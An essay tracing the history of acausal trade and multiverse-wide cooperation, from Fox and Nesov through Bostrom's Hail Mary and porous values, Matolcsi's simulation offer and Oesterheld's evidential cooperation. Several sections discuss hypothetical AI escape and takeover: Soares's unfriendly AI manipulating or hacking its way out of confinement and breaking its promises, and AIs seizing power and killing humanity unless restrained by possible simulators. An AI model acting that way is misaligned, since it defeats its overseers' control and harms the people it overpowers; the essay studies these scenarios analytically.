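Real goals would need many resources in complicated combinations, and an agent might be unable to identify any particular partner. Fox suggests that it should do favours for many possible partners, in proportion to how likely it thinks each is to exist. He expects that superintelligent agents would then receive enough in return for all of them to benefit, but he does not show this. Dai had raised the same worry, asking how traders would find each other among so many possibilities. Nesov answered that people already plan for the future without identifying each possible outcome, and that agents could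 similarly trade "in bulk". He later called this a bad analogy. He still thought trade on this scale was possible in theory, but no longer thought it was probably feasible.

### Cheating and caring about strangers

One of the two objections Fox answers is that an agent could let its partner commit and then back out at the last moment. He replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict this too. In the example, an agent with goal T in a universe full of space saves 1 unit by cheating. If S's agent certainly exists, the cheating agent loses more than it saves only if cheating makes S's agent over 20 percentage points less likely to help. Fox's reply therefore holds when the partner can predict the agent well, but not when it has only a rough idea of what agents usually do.

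The other objection is that an agent might not care about anyone it can never meet. Fox notes that people care about suffering in distant countries and wish that people long dead had not suffered. They may even be upset by the destruction of an ancient artefact that, according to other reports, never existed. These examples show that such concerns are possible, but not that they are common among possible trading partners or that people would give up much for them. He also mentions feelings for fictional characters, which are weaker evidence because hardly anyone would pay to improve a character's life.

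Fox adds that trade also requires the weaker side to have something worth offering the stronger. One later reader found his article well organised but confusing and "full of dubious assertions". Another asked whether it amounted to more than maximising expected value while guessing about parts of the universe that nobody can observe. That is a fair summary of the calculation, but the difficult part is *d*, a guess about how a stranger's choice depends on one's own.

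### Readers' questions in 2012

One reader asked whether acausal trade meant that humanity should simulate agents who would value being simulated and would simulate us in return. The answer was that people should instead give another agent what it wants if it would do the same for them in other circumstances or elsewhere in the multiverse. An agent may simply be a program, so running it is one way to give it what it wants, but not the only one.

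The reader then imagined a trade in which an AI that wants to fill the universe with smiles makes some paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser makes some smiles in return. The reader saw no reason for either AI to think the other was similar enough to cooperate. One participant replied that the newer decision theories cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and another pointed out that they do so only with agents like themselves. The person who had answered the first question called the objection important and promised to reply elsewhere, so the thread ended without an answer.

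Another question, which came out of a LessWrong meetup in Seattle, was whether AIs that trade acausally would all end up acting as if they had the same utility function. Many civilisations in a large universe may build such AIs, and each AI might bargain away most of its influence over its own region. The person asking also said they had been unable to find a good introduction to acausal trade.

One answer was that the same thing happens in ordinary trade. Economists sometimes argue, based on the Coase theorem, that people who could bargain without obstacles would reach the outcome that maximises some weighted combination of their aims, with more weight for those who started with more. Similarly, in the example of time and space, the two trading agents do exactly what they would do if both wanted to maximise the sum of T and S. But, as Nesov had argued against Dai, agents can do this without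 giving up their own goals.

Other participants doubted that an AI could know what to put into such a combination. It might predict what kinds of planets exist, what evolves on them and what the inhabitants want, but evolution can produce almost arbitrary preferences. The questioner replied that the number of AIs with a goal matters as well as the chance that the goal occurs. If a goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at all, but would then occur a million times, an AI should expect 1,000 others to have it. A critic answered that these numbers had no basis, and that nobody had shown an AI could identify such goals by thought alone.

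One participant feared that an AI built to serve humanity might wipe out humanity to please an alien species, if the aliens' AI wiped out the aliens in return. But an AI that shared human values would agree to this only if it valued the aliens' destruction more than humanity's survival, which seems unlikely. The participant preferred trades in which each AI gives up influence over faraway places and keeps control of its own region. Such trades make sense if agents care most about what happens near them, but the agents in Fox's example do not care where value is produced, and they gain by giving up their own regions when these suit the other agent's goal.

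In 2019, Armstrong set "fully" acausal trade apart but kept "acausal trade" as the general term because "the terminology is well established".

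## Bostrom, Shulman and strategy for a universe with many civilisations, 2014 to 2026

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked which goals would make an AI easy for distant civilisations to trade with, if people could choose its goal. Nesov and Fox had taken their traders' goals as given and asked what the traders could exchange.

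Bostrom was looking for fallback goals for an AI that people could program in time and that might still lead to a tolerable future. Calculating digits of pi, as an AI's only goal, would be easy to program but probably dangerous. Pursuing CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for what humanity would want on reflection, might turn out well, but nobody knew how to program it.

### Asking other superintelligences what to do

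Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach, named after the long, desperate pass in American football, is to give an AI the goal of following the lead of superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse. If some of them have values close to ours, the result could be much better than a universe of paperclips.

In the original version, our AI copies the physical structures that it believes alien superintelligences build. It would have only a rough idea of these structures, so its makers would have to define what counts as a close copy. To us, a large human is more like a small one than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but the cylinder might be closer by a crude physical measure. The makers would also have to express concepts such as space, time and matter in code.

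Another version replaces copying with an imagined request. Our AI searches its model of the world for alien superintelligences and predicts how each would respond to a message that described our AI's situation and asked for a program to run. It acts on the predicted answers without sending the message. The aliens presumably know how to put values into code, so one of them might supply a program that carries out CEV for whichever civilisation runs it. It might instead supply a program that serves only the alien's own interests.

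For this to work, the AI must estimate which superintelligences exist and what they would say. Its makers must first give it a way to recognise agents in its own model of the world and to reason about how they would answer a question that nobody asks them. Bostrom suggests combining many answers, perhaps by letting the proposed programs negotiate with each other in isolation. But if every AI's answer counts, an alien AI could gain influence by making copies of itself, so our AI would also have to work out which AIs arose independently.

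Neither version is really a trade, because our AI doesn't give the aliens influence in return for anything they do. Bostrom's "beacons" come closer to trade. Aliens might build these distinctive objects because they expect a young civilisation's AI to look for them and serve whoever built them. However, the aliens would know little about us and might be unable to help particular people on Earth. They might also waste enormous resources on competing beacons.

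### A goal that others can satisfy cheaply

Bostrom's new proposal was explicitly "to use acausal trade to implement a Hail Mary pass", and the Future of Humanity Institute announced the paper as a "creative use of acausal trade". Bostrom proposed giving our AI what he calls a porous value, which concerns a huge region but can be satisfied with hardly any of its resources.

Suppose our AI's goal is for every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe, to contain at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can make a cookie here but cannot reach other Hubble volumes, where an alien superintelligence could make one using very few of its resources. Our AI therefore has a reason to let distant AIs influence what it does here if they make cookies in return.

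Aliens who wished us well would know nothing about the individuals on Earth, but could use their influence to get our AI to look after those individuals. Bostrom also thought that sharing influence with other civilisations might be good in itself, and might make them more likely to share theirs.

People could add a porous value to whatever other goal they gave the AI. Let *M* measure how well the AI achieves its main goal, and let *C* be the share of alien AIs that make a cookie. As long as *M* isn't negative, the AI maximises

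*U* = *M*(1 + γ*C*) + ε*C*,

where γ sets the importance of cookies and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in them even if *M* is zero.

Now suppose that people try to program CEV and end up with a paperclip maximiser. By itself it might refuse to trade, perhaps because it values only paperclips that it has made. With cookies added to its goal, it still has something to trade for. Suppose that it controls 10^11 galaxies, that γ is 0.1, and that no alien AI would make a cookie without a trade. If a trade persuades 1 percent of them to make one, the expression in brackets rises from 1 to 1.001. The AI will therefore give up as much as a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10^8. (Bostrom's figure is 10^9, which is ten times what his formula gives.)

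Bostrom then assumes that the aliens get only 1 percent of this, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values have 1 percent of the influence among those aliens. That would still leave 100 galaxies for humanity, or 1,000 using Bostrom's figure.

The AI needs some reason to think that its offer affects how many cookies the aliens make, but a very weak link is enough. The 100 galaxies it would give up are a billionth of what it has, so it only has to expect *C* to rise by one in a hundred million. If it sees no link, it should give up nothing, just as an agent in Nesov's fork should serve itself if its policy makes no difference to its partner's. Bostrom acknowledged that his proposal needs acausal trade to lead to a generally cooperative equilibrium, but he suspected that a good future might depend on this anyway.

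### Recipes, copies and free riders

The cookie recipe has to be easy for us to program and for a superintelligence to guess. It should be hard for another civilisation at our level to discover, because such a civilisation might make cookies by accident or have little to offer our AI's makers. The superintelligence doesn't have to guess exactly, since it could use few resources to make a septillion different files and hope that one was right.

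Bostrom explains why the human genome would be a bad recipe. Its appeal is that only AIs from species like ours could easily find it, and those might be the friendliest. But in a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody could find the recipe. A universe large enough for others to have it would also contain civilisations whose AIs wanted cookies based on almost any other DNA. An advanced AI could then make cookies based on nearly any genome and find a trading partner, so the recipe would no longer select for partners like us.

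How the AI counts cookies also matters. If it cares about the share of Hubble volumes that contain one, and only one volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence, then no trade could raise *C* by more than 10^−200, and the AI would ignore cookies. If it cares about the share of superintelligences that make cookies, alien AIs can gain influence by copying themselves, and together they might waste as much on copying as the influence is worth. Counting only AIs that arose independently removes this incentive but gives each AI a reason to prevent others from arising.

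Too many traders could also be a problem. Our AI has a limited amount of influence to give away, so the more aliens make cookies, the less each of them gets. With enough aliens, each share would be worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie, and the aliens would gain nothing. Bostrom proposes that our AI care only about a fixed number of its nearest neighbours.

Other young civilisations might want cookies too. If aliens were already going to make every plausible kind for them, our AI could get its cookies without offering anything in return. Bostrom suggests that a cookie should count only if an alien made it specifically to trade with our AI. To check this, our AI would have to know whether the alien would still have made it if our AI had wanted a different kind. Knowing how one isolated agent's choice depends on another's is the hardest part of acausal trade, and Bostrom's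 remedy makes it part of the AI's goal.

### Several goals in one AI

Bostrom's third idea, utility diversification, does not need trading partners. An AI with a mixture of goals is less likely to give human values no weight, just as an AI that starts with a mixture of assumptions about the world is less likely to rule out the truth.

This is useful if human values are what Bostrom calls resource-satiable, meaning that modest resources go a long way towards satisfying them. Suppose an AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.9 and values them in proportion to their share of the universe. It gives human welfare a weight of 0.1 and values it in proportion to the square root of humanity's share. The AI does best by giving humanity about 0.3 percent of the universe, which provides 5.6 percent of the value humanity could get from all of it. If human welfare also grew in direct proportion to resources,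 the AI would give humanity nothing, because every galaxy would be worth more to the AI as paperclips.

Hedonistic utilitarianism is not satiable, since on this view an extra happy mind adds as much value to a population of ten billion as to one of ten. Bostrom thinks a weaker case for diversification remains, because one thing can sometimes serve two goals. Suppose we want to fill the world with duck-like things but don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If we pick one meaning at random, we have a 50 percent chance of getting nothing of value. Building an AI that wants both would be better, because it might find something that does both fairly well.

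To do this, the AI must estimate how much each goal would gain from different uses of its resources. The approach fails if none of the goals in the mixture includes anything people care about, and it could do great harm if one of them is cruel.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from AI, contributed to this part of the argument. Bostrom cites Shulman's 2010 manuscript on "basic AI drives" when he describes human values as resource-satiable. The 2014 paper thanks Stuart Armstrong, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Daniel Dewey and Jaan Tallinn for discussions, but not Shulman. Ten years later, Bostrom thanked Shulman and fifteen other people for their comments on a paper about the "cosmic host". The citation and the thanks don't show that Shulman helped to originate acausal trade.

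### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a related idea called "anthropic capture", in which an AI restrains itself because it might be in a simulation. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces this idea to Nelson's 2007 proposal to simulate rogue AIs.

The AI does not have to accept acausal reasoning. If it is in a simulation, its behaviour can cause the simulators to reward it or switch it off, so even a causal decision theorist should take that possibility into account. But the AI has to estimate how likely it is to be in a simulation and what the simulators want.

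How far this restrains the AI depends on its goal. If the AI has a limited task and is almost as likely to complete it by behaving well, as with Nelson's rogue AI, a slight suspicion that it is in a simulation is enough. But suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible and could make a million times as many by seizing power in the real world. If simulators would switch it off for seizing power but offer no extra reward for good behaviour, it should behave only if it is more than 99.9999 percent sure it is in a simulation. An AI with satiable goals is therefore easier to restrain this way and easier to trade with. However, if the AI has no idea what the simulators want, the chance that it is in a simulation gives it no reason to spare anyone.

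### Influence in larger universes

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), Wei Dai considered what other universes might mean for humanity's aims. He used the "Moral Parliament", a model by Bostrom and Ord in which delegates for the moral theories a person finds plausible bargain with each other. A delegate for total utilitarianism wants as many worthwhile lives as possible. Before learning how large the universe was, this delegate would gladly trade votes in a small universe for votes in a vast one.

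Our universe is huge, but it may be small compared with other possible universes. If so, the utilitarian delegate would have traded away its votes here, and we should worry less about wasting the resources of distant galaxies. Nobody ever made this deal, but Dai suggested that it would be rational to behave as though one had, because one should have made it. The same reasoning supports paying Omega after losing the coin toss. Dai accepted that a total utilitarian might not be persuaded.

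In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai gave total utilitarians another reason to look beyond our universe. If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark proposed, universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain simulations of ours. What we do could then affect what happens in those universes. We might escape a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might also let us out because they are kind or want someone to talk to.

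A superintelligence might not need to run a simulation, since it could work out our decisions in some other way and act on its conclusions, as predictors do in acausal trade. Dai's proposal is broader than trade, however, because exploiting a flaw in someone's computer gives its owner nothing in return.

Dai suggested this as a task for a superintelligence descended from us, not for people now. It would first decide whether the idea was good, and only then use some of our universe's resources to look for larger universes and work out how to influence them. Each step raises philosophical questions that no experiment could settle, and a single mistake might waste more value than our whole universe contains. Dai therefore wanted people to build AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities and that can correct their users' mistakes.

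He was not sure whether this was a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward persuades someone to hand over their money, but he answered that he was recommending only that we put ourselves in a position to find out what to do. This is a reasonable defence of doing more philosophy, but it leaves us with almost no guidance about larger universes themselves. One reader concluded that negotiating with other universes was a job for "a literal galaxy brain", not 21st-century human ones.

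### The cosmic host

Bostrom drew stronger practical conclusions in his draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). His "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate reality at the largest scale. It might consist of alien civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because one could exist in several independent ways. We might be in a simulation, the universe might be infinite, or there might be a multiverse.

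The host could influence places it cannot reach. If we care about what happens in its part of reality, it could influence us by making its actions there depend on what it predicts we will do here. Members of the host could also coordinate by modelling one another. This is acausal trade in all but name, and Bostrom thinks it might produce "cosmic norms", much as dealings between people and countries have produced human norms.

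Bostrom argues that we would have a prudential reason to follow these norms, because our own interests may depend on it. He also gives moral reasons. The norms might be part of what morality is, or the host might know more about morality than we do. We might also owe the host some consideration, as someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train should respect the other passengers' wish to keep the window open.

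We should therefore try to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen" that respects these norms and cooperates widely. It should not decide for itself how much influence each civilisation deserves. For example, we might favour one vote per civilisation when the actual norm is one vote per joule of energy.

Bostrom adds that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out the norms and acting on them. The host might then object to delays that greatly raised the chance of our never building one, but it might not mind a short pause to check that an AI was safe.

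We also cannot assume that the host wants us to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals we intend. If failed attempts at alignment produce AIs with many competing goals that take a lot of resources to satisfy, the host may prefer an AI with human values, which are easier to satisfy. But if nearly all failures lead to the same goal, and most of the host's members are the result of such failures, they may want us to fail too.

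This last possibility shows how little we can learn from the argument about what the norms require, since many different hosts are possible and they would want different things. The comparison with the train is weak here because the passengers have said they want the window open, whereas the host has told us nothing. The prudential reason also depends on whether the host can predict us and treats us differently as a result, and a host could exist without doing either. Bostrom's recommendation that an AI should be modest and cooperative is sensible, but there are also ordinary reasons for it.

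### Soares on what humanity could offer

Nesov suggested in 2009 that a paperclip maximiser might spare something for humanity in return for paperclips in another possible world. In 2022 Nate Soares, who had developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued that this hope rested on a misunderstanding, because agents that follow the newer decision theories do not cooperate out of kindness. A paperclip maximiser cooperates only if it expects to get more paperclips that way, so somebody has to provide paperclips in return, and whether they do has to depend on what the maximiser does.

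People might offer to release a confined AI if it will later give them half the universe. Soares thought that a real superintelligence would manipulate or hack its way out instead. If it couldn't, people might release it because they thought it 50 percent likely to keep its word. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI would give up half the universe and gain nothing by keeping its word. To make a real bargain, people would have to understand the AI well enough to tell whether this particular one would keep its word, and they would have to specify what they wanted done with their half. Soares thought that people who could do both could probably build a friendly AI instead.

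Kind civilisations elsewhere could trade with a paperclip-maximising AI on our behalf, but Soares doubted that they would buy us half a universe. In exchange, they would have to fill half of another universe with paperclips, even though making paperclips takes the fewest resources in our universe, where the AI is already at work. They could also support flourishing civilisations with fewer resources in universes that already have friendly AIs. He thought aliens who met the AI at the edge of its territory might buy stored copies of human minds from it. That would be ordinary trade and would depend on the aliens' compassion.

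Soares also considered survivors who use their half of the universe to run many copies of the AI and reward those that share. If they spend 1 percent of the universe on the reward, an AI that shares ends up with 51 percent instead of all of it. He saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans, when they might as easily reward it for filling the universe with molecule-sized corkscrews.

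### Matolcsi's ten planets

Matolcsi accepts most of these arguments but thinks they leave out the people best able to offer resources in a trade, who live in worlds where humanity builds a friendly superintelligence. He proposes that they use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an unfriendly AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does.

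The AI passes the test if it leaves humanity alive and free on Earth and changes its own code so that it will never harm humans. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then give it ten real planets. If it fails, the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi does not want to threaten the AI, partly because it might refuse to give in to threats, so he intends every simulated AI to be glad that it existed.

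An AI in the real world would not know that it was real. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. It should therefore spare the Earth if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than 1 in 11.

This calculation seems to depend on how many simulations people run. As Dai's example of the die showed, however, an agent that cares about the total result across all possible worlds should not be swayed by extra copies of itself. Let *q* be the probability that humanity succeeds, and let *P* be the total number of planets it would then pay. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips should spare the Earth if

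*q* × *P* > 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 20 percent, any offer of more than four planets is enough. If *q* is one in a million, humanity would have to give about a million planets, still a tiny part of the reachable universe. Matolcsi agreed with commenters that, for an AI like this, giving ten planets in each of a million simulations is no better than giving ten million planets in one. He still preferred many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more naively.

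He regards the proposal as basically the same as acausal trade between the worlds where humanity succeeds and those where it fails. The two can differ, because an AI that doubts its world is real can accept the offer for causal reasons, without the acausal reason it would need if it knew its world was real.

### Whether the survivors would pay enough

Soares replied to much the same proposal in comments that Matolcsi quotes. According to Matolcsi, he grudgingly agreed that it might work, but he raised several objections, including that *q* could be far smaller than our uncertainty suggests. Someone might be 20 percent confident that humanity will succeed even though the outcome is already almost settled, with humanity succeeding in nearly all future quantum branches or in almost none. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, *q* would be about 1 in 4 × 10^22. Soares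 estimated that the survivors would then struggle to buy the losers even one star with everything they had.

Matolcsi answered that we should consider how well civilisations like ours tend to do, perhaps starting from 200 years ago, as well as what can still happen from here. This argument works better for simulations than for trade. An AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation has to consider everyone who might be running one, including civilisations that split off from ours long ago. It could ignore those civilisations if it knew where it was and cared only about branches that split off after its launch. A post from May 2025 discussed whether civilisations should make some choices at random if one survivor can rescue the others. Random choices have some appeal if similar civilisations would otherwise all fail together.

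The AI might also lose more than one planet, because leaving the Earth habitable could slow its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is far more than ten planets, but only one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could lose the AI as much as one part in a hundred million. He believes enough people would be willing to compensate the AI for this loss.

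Commenters questioned whether people's descendants would keep a promise made today, since nothing can bind them to it and they will no longer be in danger. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it. The commenter replied that even this fraction would matter to future utilitarians, for whom each extra planet is worth as much as the last.

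Matolcsi accepts that total utilitarians would consider the trade a bad deal, because people in successful worlds give up more planets than they save. He makes the offer because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. His proposal therefore needs only some survivors who share this concern and are free to act on it.

Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own. If these rewarded young AIs for ignoring humanity, they would cancel out the ones humans ran, and an AI that usually won would have the resources to run many more. The commenter expected both sides to end up with roughly what they would have got by bargaining, which for humanity would be a share proportional to its chance of winning. Nobody knew whether that share would keep people alive for an hour or a billion years.

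The two sides are closer than they appear. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to spend "a substantial fraction of the universe on us", but one planet is a much smaller share. Matolcsi admits that an AI in a hurry to take over might kill a great many people first, or might not take the possibility of a simulation seriously. His argument gives some reason to doubt that an unfriendly AI would kill everyone, but it depends on unknown odds and on the generosity of people who may never exist.

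### Davidson on why anyone would simulate us

Matolcsi assumes that an AI would consider human-friendly simulators especially likely. Tom Davidson instead argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026) that our time would be especially useful to acausal traders because we are about to gain the ability to lock in deals. A simulation could show them who ends up with power after the arrival of advanced AI, what those people or AIs value, and whether they are willing to trade.

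People might also simulate the Earth for entertainment or social science research. Davidson thinks they would sell what they learned to traders in their own universe, who would then need to run fewer simulations themselves.

One commenter objected that people often produce information useful to others without selling it to them. Another suggested that entertainers might rerun the same event ten times and keep the most exciting version, which would make their results less informative to traders. Some simulations might also run so late in a universe's history that few resources are left to trade.

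A critic raised a more basic objection, that nobody has a decision theory sound enough to show that acausal trade works at all. Davidson replied that people can be confident that murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He added that traders don't all have to use the same theory, and that some trade through simulations makes sense even under causal decision theory. The critic answered that people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas, and that for decades no decision theorist had even considered updatelessness.

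The critic also expected free riding. There may be too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to study a sample and base their decisions on what is typical. A civilisation could then benefit from the general level of cooperation without contributing to it. Davidson replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each will also appear in a million simulations on average. A civilisation could reward only those it sees being generous to the civilisations they simulate.

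This would discourage free riding if the simulations were accurate and enough civilisations followed the rule, but Davidson was unsure whether civilisations could reach that point. The rule would not necessarily protect humans from an unfriendly AI. Traders who followed it would reward an AI for being generous to other traders, and the humans it had just overpowered might not count as traders.

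## From compromise between value systems to multiverse-wide cooperation, 2013 to 2026

Bostrom, Soares and Matolcsi discussed bargains with AIs whose goals differ from ours. From 2013 onwards, members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, studied deals between people with different moral aims. The parties to these deals could talk to each other and check that the other side kept its word. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that similar compromises make sense between beings who can't communicate or check on each other, as long as they think alike.

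### Deals between people

Brian Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may all do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything. His opening example is about deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who want animals to suffer less.

Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance of gaining control of a wilderness, and the loser gets nothing it wants. Each side can then expect half of what it would get by winning. A plan that kept the land wild but spared the animals their worst suffering might give each side 80 percent of what it wants. Both sides should prefer that plan, and so should a side with a 70 percent chance of winning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* argues more generally that compromise can give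 each side a larger share of what it wants than its share of power. But this depends on finding a plan that both sides like. If both sides only wanted as much land as possible, dividing it equally would give each the same half it could already expect, apart from the costs of fighting.

*Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, from the same research group, suggests bringing people with different moral views together, and asks whether it is still compromise if each side adopts some of the other's values. Dai and Nesov had disagreed about something similar in 2009. Dai thought trading agents should merge their preferences, while Nesov thought they could cooperate and keep their own.

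Toby Ord's *Moral trade* (2015) describes exchanges that both parties think make the world better. In one example, Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to a charity that fights poverty. Neither would do their part without the deal. Paul thinks that several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

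The deal requires some trust. Paul could eat meat in secret, or he might have been about to give it up anyway, in which case Victoria's money would buy nothing. Friends can usually detect either problem, but partners without causal contact cannot.

### Counterfactual trade

In March 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, posting on LessWrong as owencb, suggested in *Counterfactual trade* that some everyday moral behaviour might be a kind of acausal trade. The post starts from the difficulty of predicting whether a distant partner exists and what it will do. He thought that imagining how things might have been could make these predictions easier.

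Suppose Ann is rich and Bill is poor. Ann can easily imagine a world in which their positions are reversed, and the rich Bill in that world can imagine hers as easily. Ann could help the poor Bill in her world while the rich Bill helps the poor Ann in his. The trade is between the two rich people, and it works only if each cares about the poor version of themselves in the other's world. In Drescher's argument, a powerful ruler has a reason to be kind only if the ruler gives weight to a situation in which someone else is in charge, and Cotton-Barratt's traders do give weight to such situations.

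The resulting rule is to treat others as you would want them to treat you if you changed places. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that people could follow the Golden Rule for this reason, not that they do. His idea might also explain why people feel less obliged to strangers than to neighbours. People can more easily imagine changing places with a neighbour, and the neighbour can imagine it just as easily, so both can be more confident that the other would take part.

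He speculated that people who traded with enough counterfactual partners might end up serving roughly the same average of everyone's interests. This would resemble preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences, but would give more weight to the powerful and less to those who would not trade.

One commenter asked how a white slave owner in the early 19th-century United States could imagine changing places with a slave, since society would have to be so different that neither would be the same person. Cotton-Barratt replied that when a counterfactual is hard to imagine, people will be less confident that they have a trading partner and less likely to trade. He added that the slave could have some other sort of power over the owner in the imagined world. His reply suggests that counterfactual trade would protect people least where their positions are most unequal.

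Another commenter said that nobody can trade with a figment of their imagination. Cotton-Barratt answered that a large multiverse would contain people like those we imagine, and that imagining them is an easy way to work out what they would do. A different commenter pointed out that this would be ordinary acausal trade with someone who really exists.

Cotton-Barratt also gave an answer that does not need a multiverse. Real people may all do better if they act as though they were trading with imagined ones, and the rule is simple enough to follow. One participant compared it to helping a friend who will never repay you because "they would have done the same for me". The critic called that altruism, which seems the more natural description when there is no other world to trade with.

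### Oesterheld's argument

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applied Hofstadter's superrationality to the whole universe and called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is also the title of the EA Forum's page on it.

The argument goes like this:

1. The universe, or multiverse, is so large that it contains many beings who think about choices like this one much as we do.
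2. Because we reason alike, my helping other value systems is evidence that these beings help other value systems too.
3. Some of them have values different from mine but can do things that I would value.
4. Each of us can sometimes do a lot for other values at little cost to our own.
5. If I help others when it is cheap to do so, I should therefore expect my own values to receive more help elsewhere, and the gain may be larger than what I gave up.

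Several theories in physics and cosmology support the first step. The universe may be infinite in space, go through endless cycles of expansion and collapse, or split into branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Oesterheld adds that people who are only 50 percent confident that they live in a large universe should mostly plan for one, because their choices would be evidence about far more agents there. He notes that this argument would not persuade someone who cares about average welfare, since one person can affect the average more in a small universe.

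The third step requires that beings who decide alike can still want different things, because if everyone who reasoned well ended up with the same values, there would be little to trade. Oesterheld argues that a decision theory covers only how an agent should pursue its goals. Twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's letter game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else.

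In his main example, you care only about reducing suffering and live where hardly any is left. You could reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to you, or create a thriving society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value these. One of these agents lives in a world that already has plenty of art but also a lot of suffering that nobody has tried to relieve. If she thinks as you do, your decision to build the thriving society is evidence that she will relieve the suffering.

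In the exchanges that Nesov and Fox described, each agent predicts whether a particular partner will do its part. The agents in Oesterheld's version do not examine each other, so they avoid an endless loop of modelling each other. Because their similarity already links their choices, a human could in principle take part, although writers on acausal trade have mostly had superintelligences in mind. Oesterheld considers his mechanism a special case of acausal trade in which the agents already know enough to be correlated.

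### Two million agents

Suppose a million agents, including you, hold values X, and another million hold values Y. Each can produce either 1 unit of value for its own side or 3 units for the other. Suppose also that your decision to help Y raises every other agent's chance of helping the other side by 1 in 100,000. You should then expect about ten more holders of X to help Y, and ten more holders of Y to help X.

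| | Effect on X |
|---|---|
| **You help Y instead of X** | −1 |
| **Ten other holders of X do the same** | −10 |
| **Ten holders of Y help X** | +30 |
| **Total** | +19 |

Y gains too. It gets 33 from you and the ten others who hold X, and loses 10 because ten of its own holders help X, for a net gain of 23.

The result depends on who is correlated with you. If only the other holders of X are, then helping Y costs X 11 units and gains nothing. More generally, let *a* be the number of extra holders of X you expect to help Y if you do, and *b* the number of extra holders of Y you expect to help X. Helping is worthwhile for X if

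3*b* > 1 + *a*.

If *a* is 10, *b* must be at least 3.67. When both numbers are large, the 1 hardly matters, and *b* only has to be more than a third of *a*. A weak correlation is therefore enough if the universe has enough agents, as long as your choice isn't much more closely correlated with the choices of people who share your values than with everyone else's.

A causal decision theorist ignores the 10 and the 30, because nothing you do affects any of these agents. Only your own loss of 1 remains, so you should help X.

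### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Johannes Treutlein argued that people unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should consider how much is at stake under each theory, as well as how likely each is to be right. In a large universe, more is usually at stake under evidential theory, because it counts what your choice indicates about everyone whose choices are correlated with yours.

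In the example, evidential theory says that helping Y gains X 19 units and causal theory says that it loses 1. If *c* is your confidence in evidential theory, helping has the higher expected value when

19*c* > 1 − *c*,

which means *c* > 5 percent. With a hundred million agents on each side, you would expect a thousand extra helpers from each side, and the gain would be 1,999. A confidence of just over 0.05 percent would then be enough.

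Few people who have studied the subject can be that sure of causal theory. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favoured taking one. But the wager assumes that a unit of value counts equally under both theories. It also requires acting on a theory that one thinks is almost certainly false, merely because the stakes are so high under that theory. Chi Nguyen, who answered common objections to ECL in 2024, is also uncomfortable with betting on philosophical views that one finds absurd, but denies that evidential theory is one of them.

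The wager supports following evidential theory, which does not always recommend cooperating. If only the holders of X are correlated with you, helping Y loses 11 units under evidential theory, and both theories recommend against it.

### Agreeing on a compromise

With only two value systems and two options, it is clear what counts as helping. Real agents have many options and may share the universe with thousands of value systems. Oesterheld proposes that they all act as if they wanted to maximise the same compromise utility function,

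*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* measures how good an outcome is by one cooperator's standards and each λ is the weight that those standards receive. He gets this form from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the compromise, like each cooperator, ranks gambles by their expected utility, and that it ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does. The compromise must then be a weighted sum of their utilities.

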